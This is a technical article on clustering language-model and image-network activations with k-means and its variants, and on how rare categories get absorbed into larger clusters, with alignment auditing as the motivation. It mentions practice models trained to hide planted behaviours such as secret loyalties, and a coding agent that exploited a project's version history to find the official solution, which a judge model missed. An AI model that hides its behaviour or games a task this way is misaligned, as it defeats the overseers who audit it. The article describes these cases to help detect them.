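# Clustering neural network activations into a few concepts, and how rare categories are lost

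## Activations, prototypes and what an auditor wants from them

Clustering a neural network's activations summarises what the network computes internally. A researcher runs many inputs through a trained network, records the numbers at one of its intermediate layers, sorts these records into a limited number of groups and picks one representative for each group. Someone then looks at a few members of each group and writes a short description. The result is a list of perhaps fifty or a thousand entries that stands in for millions of records. Researchers have used such lists to find out which distinctions a network makes and, more recently, to look for behaviour that nobody intended. Rare kinds of input matter a lot for that second use, and they can easily end up without an entry of their own.

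### From an input to a vector

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that one layer computes for one input or one piece of an input. It has hundreds or thousands of entries (1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model), so it marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. A person can learn very little from any single number, which has no units. The point's position is more useful, because inputs that the network handles in similar ways tend to have activations near each other. Clustering relies on that tendency.

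Most inputs produce many activations. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one activation per token at every layer, so a page of 500 tokens gives 500 activations per layer. Many image networks do the same for overlapping patches, with hundreds of patches per image. The researcher therefore has to decide what each point will represent before clustering.

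The most detailed option is to keep every token's vector. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) does this when mapping general text, but uses only the last token's vector when comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The last token can reasonably represent a whole prompt because a language model computes its activation from everything that came before. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) wanted to group reasoning steps, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the token vectors within each sentence because tokens were too short for this purpose and paragraphs were too long. The choice also affects how many groups are appropriate. The clustering in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses 1,000 groups for token vectors but only 50 for vectors that summarise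 a whole input.

Averaging makes it harder to detect something that appears in only a few tokens. If one token in a twenty-token sentence has an unusual vector, the sentence's average moves by only a twentieth of that token's displacement, so the sentence may look ordinary.

### Nearest prototypes

A *prototype* is the single vector that stands for a group of activations. Once a method has chosen its prototypes, it assigns each activation to the nearest one.

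Suppose each activation had only two numbers, so that it could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Put prototype A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 4). The points equally far from A and B form a vertical line two units to the right of A. The points equally far from A and C form a horizontal line two units above A, and a diagonal line separates B from C. These three borders meet at (2, 2) and divide the sheet into three regions, one for each prototype. An activation at (1, 1.5) falls in A's region, and one at (3, 1) falls in B's.

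The borders stay flat in any number of dimensions. A point x on the border between prototypes p and q satisfies ‖x − p‖² = ‖x − q‖². Expanding both sides and cancelling ‖x‖² gives 2x·(q − p) = ‖q‖² − ‖p‖², the equation of a flat surface. The resulting division of space is called a Voronoi partition. The same principle applies to methods that measure the angle between vectors instead of the straight-line distance, as Rumbelow does after subtracting a centre that all the activations roughly share.

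This rule assigns every activation to a prototype, however far away the nearest one is. An activation at (9, 3) is assigned to B even though it lies nearly six units from B and further from A and C. The assignment records only which prototype was nearest, not the distance to it. If the researcher added a fourth prototype at (9, 3), the stray activation would get its own region, taken mostly from B's. The number of prototypes allowed is the *budget*, written k. Many methods fix k in advance. Rumbelow instead fixes a distance threshold, so the number of prototypes depends on the data.

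There are two main kinds of prototype. A *centroid*, which the standard method k-means uses, is the average of a cluster's members. An *exemplar* is an activation that the network actually produced for some input. Rumbelow prefers exemplars for building the partition, partly because an average may not resemble anything the network computes. For example, the average of two tight groups lies in the empty space between them. An exemplar also comes with the text that produced it, which a person can read. Averages smooth over the quirks of individual members, and Rumbelow stores them as well.

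### Earlier work

Researchers were clustering activations well before modern language models. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) clustered the hidden-layer activations of a small network that read strings one symbol at a time. They found that the activations carried information about the whole sequence so far.

Jeffrey Elman, who had introduced the architecture, published a better-known demonstration in 1990. He trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences, built from a vocabulary of 29 words. He averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages hierarchically. Hierarchical clustering typically starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly joins the closest groups until all the vectors are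 in a single tree. Nouns and verbs fell on separate branches, and the nouns divided further into animate and inanimate, although the codes for the words did not mark these classes. A tree with 29 leaves fits on a page, so Elman could read all of it.

Nobody can inspect a million activation vectors one by one. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) took the activation of one random patch from each of a million images, using the image classifier InceptionV1. They flattened the points into two dimensions with an algorithm that tries to keep neighbours together, laid a grid over the result, averaged the activations in each cell and generated a picture to represent each average. The map exposed a mistake in the network. One detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and mouth, and when they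 pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to great white shark. The grid divides the flattened map rather than the original space, so its cells are not nearest-prototype regions. They also tried k-means, but judged the pictures made from its centroids less interpretable.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered activations from BERT, a language model with twelve layers. They took about 210,000 word occurrences from news text and used one vector per occurrence at each layer, averaging the vectors of the pieces when BERT splits a word. They then used hierarchical clustering to group each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters. The sample was small because their method needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. People then read some of the clusters.

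### Category, cluster and label

A *category* is a kind of input or content that really differs from others, whether or not any method finds it. A *cluster* is the set of activations that a method assigns to one prototype. A *label* is the short description someone later gives the cluster. The readings that Dalvi and colleagues collected give several reasons not to take a label like "places in Germany" as proof that the network has a category of German places and that the labeled cluster holds it.

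Three annotators examined 279 clusters, drawn at random from the 1,000 in BERT's final layer. They could find no meaning in 36 of them. Those 36 may be accidents of the method, or they may reflect some regularity that people don't recognise. Dalvi and colleagues allow for the second possibility, but the annotations aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The clusters also fit poorly with linguists' existing categories. Dalvi and colleagues counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words carried the same tag. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, the best result for any tag set they tried. Merging the parts of speech into nine coarse ones raised the figure to 50%. Some of the mismatch comes from the clusters' finer distinctions. Decimal numbers are a single part of speech, but BERT's activations for them fell into at least two clusters, one for percentages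 and one for sums of money. Another cluster combined words that a person might keep apart, grouping words for mothers, aunts and grandmothers with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny". A reader could label that cluster "women" or "domestic roles", and the two labels suggest rather different conclusions about the model. Many clusters received more than one label for similar reasons.

A label can also miss a distinction that the clustering captured. Rumbelow gives the example of a grammatical role that always occurs with a stronger signal for the word itself. A fine enough partition may separate the roles within each word, but a label based on what a cluster's members have in common still names only the word.

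The worrying case for an audit is a *lost category*, a category that is not the majority in any cluster. Its activations are grouped with those of other categories, like the stray point at (9, 3), and the labels on those clusters describe the other categories.

### The main alternative

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*, and several latents can be active at once, whereas clustering assigns each activation to one group. The activation at a French colour word, for example, might be rebuilt as some amount of "colour" plus some amount of "French". SAE dictionaries are usually large. The one in Rumbelow's main comparison has 16,384 latents, and others have millions, so reading a whole dictionary takes even longer than reading a set of clusters.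 Venhoff and colleagues instead trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents, which they treat as a form of clustering.

### What the auditor is after

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. They built 56 practice models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to admit to it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, may appear only in specific contexts.

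Auditors often don't know what to look for, a difficulty that *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) treats as fundamental to AI safety. If they did know, they could write a test for it and would have little need for clusters. An automated judge has the same problem. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) asked the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to assess a coding agent's action of looking up the official solution in a project's version history. The model judged this routine, and objected only after it was given a report describing the exploit. Zhong and colleagues therefore want software to arrange the material and a person to decide what counts as bad. They measure success by how many items the person has to inspect to find the first confirmed problem. Their tool groups summaries of an agent's actions rather than activations, but the person reading them has much the same task.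 In one of their cases, 79 of the agent's 4,006 actions, about 2%, involved the version history.

The auditor wants a list that is short enough to read but includes the unusual behaviour, and these aims conflict. Suppose that a hundred of a million activations come from that behaviour. With k = 50, the average cluster has 20,000 members. If all hundred land in one cluster of that size, they make up half a percent of it, and a reader who looks at twenty random members has roughly a 10% chance of seeing one. With k = 10,000, the average cluster has a hundred members and the behaviour could fill one by itself, but at a minute per cluster the list takes 167 hours to read. Automating the reading only partly solves this, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that their auditing agents sometimes had the relevant evidence but failed to tell it from noise.

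Researchers with other goals have mostly resolved the conflict in favour of the short list. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters partly to avoid many small ones with fewer than five distinct words each. That is reasonable for a catalogue of linguistic concepts, but an auditor may be looking for one of those small clusters. Venhoff and colleagues wanted categories that people can understand and a taxonomy that covers the full range of reasoning steps. Their combined quality score kept rising with the number of categories, but the gains shrank at around 10 to 20, and they settled on 5 to 15 for each model. The levelling-off is decent evidence that the taxonomy includes the common kinds of step, but much weaker evidence about a step that occurs once in ten thousand sentences, because including or omitting it would hardly change such a score.

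Clusters don't have to be of average size, though. A method could in principle assign one of its 50 prototypes to the 100 unusual activations and cover the other 999,900 with the remaining 49. Whether it does depends on what it minimises when placing the prototypes.

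## How k-means chooses its prototypes

K-means tries to make one number, the squared error, as small as possible. For activations x₁ to xₙ it is

E = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − p(xᵢ)‖²

where p(xᵢ) is the prototype nearest to xᵢ. An activation that sits exactly on its prototype adds nothing to the sum. One at distance 2 adds 4, and one at distance 10 adds 100, as much as 25 activations at distance 2. Each activation counts once, and nothing in the formula refers to categories or to what a reader might want to know.

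No formula directly gives the best positions for the prototypes, and checking every possible grouping would take too long. There are 90 ways to sort six activations into three clusters, but the number of ways to sort a million into 64 has about 1.8 million digits. Researchers use a shortcut that Stuart Lloyd worked out at Bell Labs in 1957 for encoding signals. It usually finds a good placement quickly, though not always the best one.

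### Assigning and averaging

Lloyd's procedure starts with k prototypes, often activations picked from the data, and alternates between two steps. The assignment step assigns each activation to its nearest prototype. The averaging step then moves each prototype to the average of the activations assigned to it. The procedure stops when an assignment step leaves every activation with the same prototype as before.

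For example, the six one-number activations 0, 2, 10, 12, 20 and 22 form three obvious pairs, so k = 3 is a natural choice. If the provisional prototypes are 0, 10 and 12, two of them are in the middle pair and none is near 20 and 22. In the assignment step, 2 joins the prototype at 0, while 20 and 22 join the one at 12, which is the closest to them. The squared error is 2² + 8² + 10² = 168. In the averaging step, the prototype at 0 moves to 1, the one at 10 stays there because only the activation 10 is assigned to it, and the one at 12 moves to 18. The error falls to 58, which completes one iteration. At the start of the next, the activation 12 is six units from the prototype at 18 but only two from the one at 10, so it switches to the one at 10.

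| Step | Clusters | Prototypes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | {0, 2}, {10}, {12, 20, 22} | 0, 10, 12 | 168 |
| Average | {0, 2}, {10}, {12, 20, 22} | 1, 10, 18 | 58 |
| Assign | {0, 2}, {10, 12}, {20, 22} | 1, 10, 18 | 26 |
| Average | {0, 2}, {10, 12}, {20, 22} | 1, 11, 21 | 6 |

Another assignment step changes nothing, so the procedure stops. No other placement of three prototypes gives a squared error below 6.

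The error can't rise at either step. During assignment, an activation changes prototype only if the new one is nearer, so its own contribution to the sum shrinks. For the averaging step, let μ be the average of a cluster's m members and p any other position for its prototype. Then

Σ‖x − p‖² = Σ‖x − μ‖² + m‖p − μ‖².

This follows from writing x − p as (x − μ) + (μ − p) and expanding the square. The cross term contains Σ(x − μ), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Moving the prototype from p to μ therefore reduces the error by exactly m‖p − μ‖². In the example, the cluster {12, 20, 22} has an error of 164 around 12 and 56 around 18, a difference of 3 × 6² = 108.

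The error drops every time an activation moves to a nearer prototype, so k-means never returns to a grouping it has left. Because the number of groupings is finite, k-means must eventually stop. On large datasets, researchers usually end the run earlier, once the error has almost levelled off.

K-means can stop at a grouping that isn't the best one. If the prototypes for the same six activations start at 0, 2 and 12, the first two keep one activation each, and the third moves to 16, the average of the remaining four. The border between 2 and 16 is at 9, so the activation at 10 stays in the third group, and the procedure stops with a squared error of 104. The two pairs on the right share one prototype because the pair on the left takes up the other two.

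A much better solution is close by. Moving the prototype at 2 to the right while holding the others still would raise the error to 105 at position 3 and 108 at position 4, then lower it to 97 at position 5. From there, Lloyd's procedure would reduce the error to 6. But it can't get there from position 2, because neither of its steps can increase the error. The solution where it stops is a *local optimum*, meaning that small changes make it worse, although a large one would make it better. The usual remedy is to run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest error.

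### Centring and scaling

Researchers often prepare the activations before clustering them. In many language models, the activations at a layer share a large common component, so the points lie far from the origin. *Centring* subtracts the average activation from every vector. On its own, this has no effect on k-means, because shifting every point by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. Centring matters when researchers then rescale every vector to length 1, as they often do.

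For two vectors u and v of length 1 with an angle θ between them, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ. The squared distance is 0 if they point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they point in opposite directions. After scaling to length 1, the distance between activations therefore depends only on their directions, which depend on where the origin is. Suppose the average activation in a dataset is (100, 0).

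| Activation | Scaled without centring | Centred, then scaled |
|---|---|---|
| (90, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (110, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (100, 3) | (1.00, 0.03) | (0, 1) |
| (100, 30) | (0.96, 0.29) | (0, 1) |

The main reason to centre activations before scaling them to unit length is that an activation's direction then describes how it differs from the average. Without centring, scaling makes the activations (90, 0) and (110, 0) identical, although they lie on opposite sides of the average. Centring first places them as far apart as two unit vectors can be.

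The bottom two rows show the drawbacks of scaling. Once the data are centred, a vector's length is its distance from the average activation, and scaling discards this distance. (100, 3) and (100, 30) differ from the average in the same direction but by very different amounts, and after scaling k-means can't separate them. Scaling can also magnify noise. An activation at (100.1, 0) is almost equal to the average, but scaling moves it to the same point as (110, 0).

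The discarded length is sometimes informative. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* scores a token for a concept by taking the dot product of the token's activation and a vector that represents the concept. This equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For most concepts in one Llama model, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10% of the tokens labelled with the concept passed. Scaling activations to unit length keeps the cosine but removes the activation's length, so a token that scored high because its activation was long would no longer stand out.

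The argument for scaling activations to unit length is that it prevents a few of them from dominating. Language models often produce some extremely long vectors, particularly at the first token of a text, and squaring the distances increases their influence further. Without scaling, k-means may well use some of its prototypes for these vectors. After scaling, no two activations can be more than 2 units apart.

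K-means can favor loose clusters when it assigns an activation that doesn't resemble any cluster. The average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they are all identical, and it gets shorter the more their directions differ, so a tight cluster has a longer centroid than a loose one. Suppose an activation is at 60 degrees to two centroids, one of length 0.9 and one of length 0.5. The squared distances are 0.91 and 0.75, so the activation joins the looser cluster, where a reader is less likely to notice that it doesn't belong. Spherical k-means, a variant, avoids this by rescaling each centroid to length 1 after averaging, so that only the angles matter.

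### Flat k-means and trees of splits

The version described so far, *flat* k-means, places all k prototypes at once. Each assignment step computes n × k distances, or about two billion for a million activations and 2,048 prototypes. Comparing every activation with every other would take about 500 billion distances. The hierarchical method that Dalvi and colleagues applied to BERT starts from such pairwise comparisons, so it needs a lot of memory.

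*Bisecting* k-means starts with everything in one cluster and splits it by running k-means with k = 2. It then splits one of the resulting clusters, usually the largest or the one with the highest squared error, and repeats this until it reaches the desired number of clusters. Each split is a small problem, and the result is a tree, which is easier to browse than an unordered list.

The drawback is that early splits are final. If the first split of the same six activations starts from 2 and 20, the border falls at 11 and the clusters are {0, 2, 10} and {12, 20, 22}. Their averages are 4 and 18, and the border between those is also at 11, so the split does not change. Splitting the right-hand cluster gives {12} and {20, 22}. The three prototypes are then 4, 12 and 21, and the squared error is 58, compared with 6 for the best flat solution. Further splits could lower the error, but they could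 not put 10 and 12 back in the same cluster. Running a few rounds of flat k-means from the final prototypes would fix this case, because 10 is closer to 12 than to 4.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, used bisecting k-means on the image classifier ResNet50. They sampled 50,000 activations per layer and set k to eight times the number of channels (entries in each activation). This gives between 2,048 and 16,384 clusters per layer, so in the widest layers a cluster has only about three members on average. They preferred this method to an SAE partly because each centroid is an average of real activations, and a person can check it by looking at its nearest neighbours.

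Their other reason was accuracy. They measured error as the length of the part of an activation that a method failed to rebuild, divided by the length of the activation, and the centroids had lower error than the SAE in six of the eight layers they report. This is weak evidence for k-means. They rebuilt each activation from a weighted mixture of centroids rather than from its nearest centroid alone, and their sparsity figures imply that each mixture used roughly ten to a hundred centroids. The SAE was also a poor baseline in those six layers, where its error was between 1.25 and 1.90, compared with 1 for replacing every activation with zeros.

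A *recursive* scheme splits every cluster in two at each level, whereas bisecting k-means picks one cluster to split at a time. Starting from 64 clusters, five levels of splitting give 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 final clusters, or *leaves*. Each of the 64 starting clusters ends up with 32 leaves, however much of the data it holds.

### A run on Qwen2.5-7B

A recursive clustering of this kind from 2026 used activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model. The input text was 50,000 documents from a version of the Pile, a large public collection for training language models. The run dropped documents shorter than 512 tokens and truncated the rest to that length. It then recorded the layer 20 activation of every token except the first in each document, which gave nearly 25 million activations.

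The prototypes were fitted to only a random million of the activations, about 4%. After centring and scaling, flat k-means placed 64 centroids using the full million. Five rounds of splitting followed, each dividing every cluster in two using only the activations in that cluster. Counting one iteration at each level, an activation is compared with 64 centroids at the top and two at each of the five lower levels, 74 in total. Flat k-means with k = 2,048 would need 2,048 comparisons per activation in each iteration.

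The final step assigned each of the 25 million activations to the nearest of the 2,048 leaf centroids, an average of about 12,000 activations per leaf. Because this step compared each activation with every leaf, an activation near the border of an early split could end up on the other side. In the six-number example, 10 would go to the leaf at 12 and therefore to the upper cluster around 18, although 10 is closer to the cluster around 4. A cluster near the top of such a tree is a union of leaves, so its shape can differ from the region produced by the original k-means split.

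Even the 64 top-level clusters were fairly easy to interpret. They included adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. Drug codes are a narrow topic for one of only 64 prototypes, but the Pile contains many biomedical papers, and what counts as common depends on the text the researcher uses.

The lower splits varied in quality. The noun cluster divided well, first into physical things and social and abstract ones. The physical side then divided into objects and spaces, and the other side into concepts and groups. The verb cluster's first split made little sense, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" appearing on both sides. Some other splits also put the same words on both sides, or produced a cluster of a single word.

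Bad splits are expected because the scheme cuts every cluster in two, whether or not it contains two groups. If it contains three, either two of them stay together or one is divided. If it is a single round cloud, the cut is more or less arbitrary. The activations in a cluster of verbs may also differ more by context than by word, so a split that looks senseless from the words alone could still have the lowest squared error. Good clusters can still form below a bad split near the top. Further down the verb branch, for example, one leaf collected "was" and "were".

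### Choosing the number of clusters

The squared error can't be used directly to choose k, because more prototypes always allow a lower error. With the prototypes placed as well as possible for each k, the error for the six activations falls from 406 to 106, 6, 4, 2 and 0 as k goes from 1 to 6. At k = 6, every activation is its own prototype, so the summary is as long as the data.

The *elbow* method is to plot the error against k and use the value of k at the bend. Here the second prototype reduces the error by 300, the third by 100, and each later one by only 2, so the bend is clearly at k = 3.

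The *silhouette* method measures how much better each activation fits its own cluster than the next best one. For a given activation, let a be the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1. With three clusters, the activation 10 has a = 2 and b = 9, giving 7/9, or about 0.78. The average silhouette over all six activations is 0.58 for k = 2, 0.79 for k = 3 and 0.52 for k = 4, so this method also gives k = 3.

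Real activations don't fall into such tidy pairs. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues found both methods unreliable on activations for about 250,000 word occurrences from BERT and six related models. They used hierarchical clustering, merging at each step the two clusters whose union added the least squared error. This procedure differs from k-means, but choosing k poses the same difficulty. The error kept falling as k increased, with no bend in the curve, and at high k many clusters contained fewer than five words. The silhouette was best at only 10 clusters, far too few for the distinctions they wanted to study.

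They then tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and chose 1,000 by judgement, as a compromise between many tiny clusters and a few huge ones. They accept that it may not be the best value. Dalvi and colleagues also used 1,000 on BERT, but this isn't independent support, since the same six people wrote both papers.

Scoring clusters by how well they match known categories wouldn't have settled the question either, because tiny clusters match too easily. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster containing only "good" and "great", which counts as a perfect match for "adjective". A clustering made up of such fragments would score very highly. Coherence is no better a guide, because in the Qwen run a language model judged the clusters almost as coherent at k = 64 as at k = 2,048.

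Sajjad and colleagues also repeated their analysis with 600 clusters and found largely the same trends in which kinds of linguistic category matched clusters at which layers. This supports their conclusions about broad patterns across many clusters. For an auditor, though, these trends have the same weakness as the silhouette and the quality score that Venhoff and colleagues used, which is that small groups of activations barely affect them. If a hundred activations out of a million went from the worst possible silhouette to the best, the average silhouette would rise by only 0.0002.

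The choice of k is usually based on something other than the data. Kim and colleagues based k on the layer's width so that k-means, the SAE and a third method would all have dictionaries of the same size. An auditor might base it on how many clusters someone has time to read. The choice is less pressing with a tree, since a single fit provides several levels of detail. The Qwen run offers 64, 128 and so on up to 2,048 clusters, and a reader can start at the top of the tree and go deeper where something looks odd.

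Raising k doesn't guarantee that the extra prototypes go where an auditor would want them. In the Qwen run, each of the 64 top-level clusters had 32 leaves. In one cluster, at least three leaves were for the word "in": one for its use after a verb, one for its use in medical text and one for its use at the start of a sentence.

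## Why frequent categories take prototypes from rare ones

A good k-means solution places prototypes where they reduce squared error the most. Giving a prototype to a rare category of a hundred activations, far from everything else, reduces the error of each one by a large amount. Giving a second prototype to a common category reduces the error of thousands of activations slightly, and these small reductions can easily add up to more than the hundred large ones. Moving a prototype from the rare category to the common one lowers the total error if it removes more error from the common category than it adds to the rare one.

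### The cost of sharing a prototype

Suppose two groups of n₁ and n₂ activations have averages a distance D apart. If each group has its own prototype, the best position for it is the group's average. If they share one, the best position is the average of all n₁ + n₂ activations, which lies on the line between the two group averages, nearer to the larger group's. It is n₂D/(n₁ + n₂) from the first group's average and n₁D/(n₁ + n₂) from the second's.

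Moving a prototype a distance s away from the average of its m members adds ms² to the squared error. Adding this up for both groups gives the *merge cost*:

n₁ · (n₂D/(n₁ + n₂))² + n₂ · (n₁D/(n₁ + n₂))² = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) · D²

The spread within each group doesn't appear in the formula because it contributes the same amount whether or not the groups share a prototype.

The fraction n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) is always less than the size of the smaller group, but at least half of it. If one group is much rarer than the other, merging them therefore increases the squared error by roughly the number of rare activations times D². A category with 100 times fewer activations has to be ten times as far away for merging to cause the same increase.

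The hierarchical clustering that Sajjad and colleagues used always merges the two clusters with the smallest linkage distance, so it too tends to absorb small groups early unless they are far from everything else.

### The gain from a second prototype

Now suppose that a group of N activations gets a second prototype. Along one axis, the group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve, also called Gaussian) with variance v. The natural use of the extra prototype is to cut the group in half at its average. The upper half then has its own average √(2v/π) above the middle, or about 0.8 standard deviations, and the lower half has one equally far below. The two halves have N/2 members each and are 2√(2v/π) apart, so the merge cost formula gives the error that separating them removes:

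(N/2)(N/2)/N · 4 · (2v/π) = N · (2/π) · v

Since 2/π is about 0.64, splitting the group in half removes about 64% of its squared error along that axis, and no other pair of prototype positions removes more. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (2018) includes a proof that the best prototypes for a normal distribution are symmetric about its centre. The lowest possible error scales with the variance, so the 64% figure holds for both wide and narrow distributions.

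A rare category keeps its own prototype only if merging it with another category would increase the total squared error by more than the prototype could reduce it elsewhere. That reduction could come from halving a single category or from separating two that share a prototype. For instance, if two common categories of 5,000 activations each share a prototype and their averages are 2 units apart, separating them reduces the error by 2,500 × 4 = 10,000. A category of 100 activations would have to be about 10 units from its nearest large neighbour for its own prototype to reduce the error as much.

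### A category that loses its prototype

Suppose category A has 10,000 activations that follow a normal distribution along one axis, with mean 0 and variance 1. Category C has 100 activations, all at 5 on the same axis. C is clearly distinct, because A's distribution puts fewer than one activation in a million above 5. The clustering uses k = 2 prototypes, enough for one per category.

Merging C with A increases the total squared error by 10,000 × 100/10,100 × 25, or about 2,475. Splitting A in half reduces it by 10,000 × 2/π, or about 6,366. The second prototype therefore reduces the error much more by splitting A than by representing C.

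Starting k-means from the arrangement an auditor would want, with one prototype at 0 and the other exactly on C, doesn't help. The border between them is at 2.5, and about 62 of A's activations lie beyond it. These join C's cluster and pull its average down to 4.17. The prototype moves to that average, which lowers the border, so more of A's activations join and the prototype moves down further.

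| Round | Members from A | Members from C | Position of the prototype afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 5 |
| 1 | 62 | 100 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 190 | 100 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 508 | 100 | 2.54 |
| 4 | 1,122 | 100 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 1,901 | 100 | 1.61 |
| Final | about 4,510 | 100 | 0.97 |

These figures come from the exact normal curve, so a random sample of 10,000 activations would give slightly different ones. By round 2, C is a minority in its own cluster, which makes it a lost category. In the end it makes up about 2% of a cluster of roughly 4,610 activations. Someone reading twenty random members of that cluster has about a one in three chance of seeing any activation from C, and would probably mistake a single odd one for noise.

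The other prototype settles at −0.72. The squared error falls to about 5,330, from about 10,000 with one prototype on each category. K-means has reduced the squared error, as it is designed to do, but the auditor no longer has a separate prototype for C.

For two clusters, He (2024) notes in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* that minimising the squared error is equivalent to maximising N₁N₂‖μ₁ − μ₂‖², where N₁ and N₂ are the cluster sizes and μ₁ and μ₂ their centroids. This quantity is the increase in squared error from merging the two clusters, multiplied by the total number of activations. Because that total is fixed, the k-means objective is to find the two clusters whose merger would increase the squared error most.

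If C has its own cluster, the quantity is 100 × 10,000 × 5², or 25 million. At the end of the run it is about 4,611 × 5,489 × 1.69², or 72 million. The centroids are a third as far apart as in the first case, but the product of the sizes is 25 times as large. For a fixed total, that product is highest when the two clusters are equal in size, which He gives as the reason for k-means's bias towards clusters of similar size. This explanation leaves out the distance between the centroids, which can outweigh the sizes if it is large enough.

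### How far away is far enough

If C is at 10 instead of 5, merging it with A would add about 9,901 to the total squared error, more than the 6,366 that splitting A in half would remove. The prototype that starts on C stays there, because the border between prototypes at 0 and 10 is at 5 and practically none of A lies beyond it.

Merging C with A adds as much error as splitting A in half removes when C is at a distance of about 8.0. This comparison overstates the error from merging, because it assumes C joins the whole of A. Once A has two prototypes, C joins only the nearer half, whose average is 0.8 units closer. Calculating the best placements directly shows that C gets its own prototype only beyond a distance of about 9.

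At somewhat shorter distances, C can keep its prototype because k-means gets stuck in a local optimum. If C is at 7 and a prototype starts on it, the prototype settles at 6.91 and C remains the majority in its cluster. The squared error is then about 9,990. Splitting A in half would reduce the error to about 7,330, but k-means can't reach that placement from there. An auditor would prefer the local optimum because it preserves C. However, the usual remedy of trying several starting points and keeping the result with the lowest error would discard it if any other run split A in half.

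### Larger budgets

Two prototypes is an extreme case. As the number of prototypes grows, each extra one for A reduces the error by less, and eventually merging C with another category would add more error than the next prototype for A would remove.

Suppose that A also has variance 1 along many other axes, independently of one another. After one prototype has halved A along one axis, another can halve either part along a fresh axis, where the part still has variance 1. If A already holds m prototypes with equal shares, each covers 10,000/m activations, and halving one of these clusters saves

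(10,000/m) · (2/π) ≈ 6,366/m

The gain from each extra prototype falls as 1/m. The error added by merging C is larger than this gain once m exceeds 6,366/2,475, or about 2.6. If C has only 10 activations, merging it adds an error of about 250, so A has to hold about 26 prototypes before C gets one.

| Activations in C | Merge cost | Prototypes A must hold | With exact halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,475 | 2.6 | 4 |
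| 10 | 250 | 25.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 25 | 255 | 256 |

The last column is higher because clusters shrink in steps, not smoothly. When A has two clusters of 5,000, halving either one saves 3,183, which is more than C's 2,475. A therefore gets a third prototype and then a fourth before the next gain drops to 1,592. The smooth formula is a fair approximation of these steps.

If A varies along only one axis, as in the original example, C is still a lost category in the best placement with k = 3. The squared error is about 3,200 when C shares a prototype and about 3,580 when it has its own. With k = 4, the best placement gives one prototype to C and three to A.

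For a rare category of n activations next to a common one of N, the number of prototypes the common one has to hold first is roughly

m ≈ 0.64 · (N/n) · (v/D²)

The auditor looking for a hundred unusual activations among a million can use this as a rough guide. If the unusual activations lie five standard deviations from the rest, m is about 255, so 50 prototypes would be too few and 10,000 would be more than enough. If they were twice as far away, m would be a quarter as large.

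These numbers assume that C has no spread, that merging C always adds as much error as merging it with the whole of A, that A is a single normal cloud with equal variance along every axis it can be halved along, and that k-means finds the best placement for each budget. In real activations, some axes have much more variance than others, so later halvings reduce the error less and the gain falls faster than 1/m. This makes C more likely to get its own prototype. But the common activations also come from many categories, and separating two of those can reduce the error far more than halving either one, which leaves C less likely to get a prototype. The formula gives the order of magnitude and shows how the requirement changes with size and distance, but an auditor shouldn't expect the exact figure to hold for a particular network.

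The calculation supports the common advice to use more clusters than there are categories. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) illustrates this with a two-dimensional dataset of three very unequal groups, where k-means fails to recover the groups with k = 3 but does better with k = 6. The paper proposes starting with many small, pure clusters, and cites a suggestion to use a quarter as many clusters as data points. For a million activations, that would be 250,000 clusters, far more than anyone could read, so a later step would have to merge or filter them without losing the rare categories again.

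### The uniform effect

K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size even when the true categories differ greatly in size. Researchers who study clustering on real data call this bias the *uniform effect*. They usually measure it with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average. It is 0 if all clusters are the same size and grows as the sizes become more unequal.

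Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, found that the coefficient of variation of k-means cluster sizes usually falls between about 0.3 and 1.0. With a million activations and k = 50, the average cluster has 20,000 activations, and this range corresponds to a standard deviation of 6,000 to 20,000. A cluster of 100 would be about one standard deviation below the average if the coefficient were 1.0, and more than three below if it were 0.3. They also found that entropy, a common measure of cluster quality, tends to give better scores to methods that even out cluster sizes.

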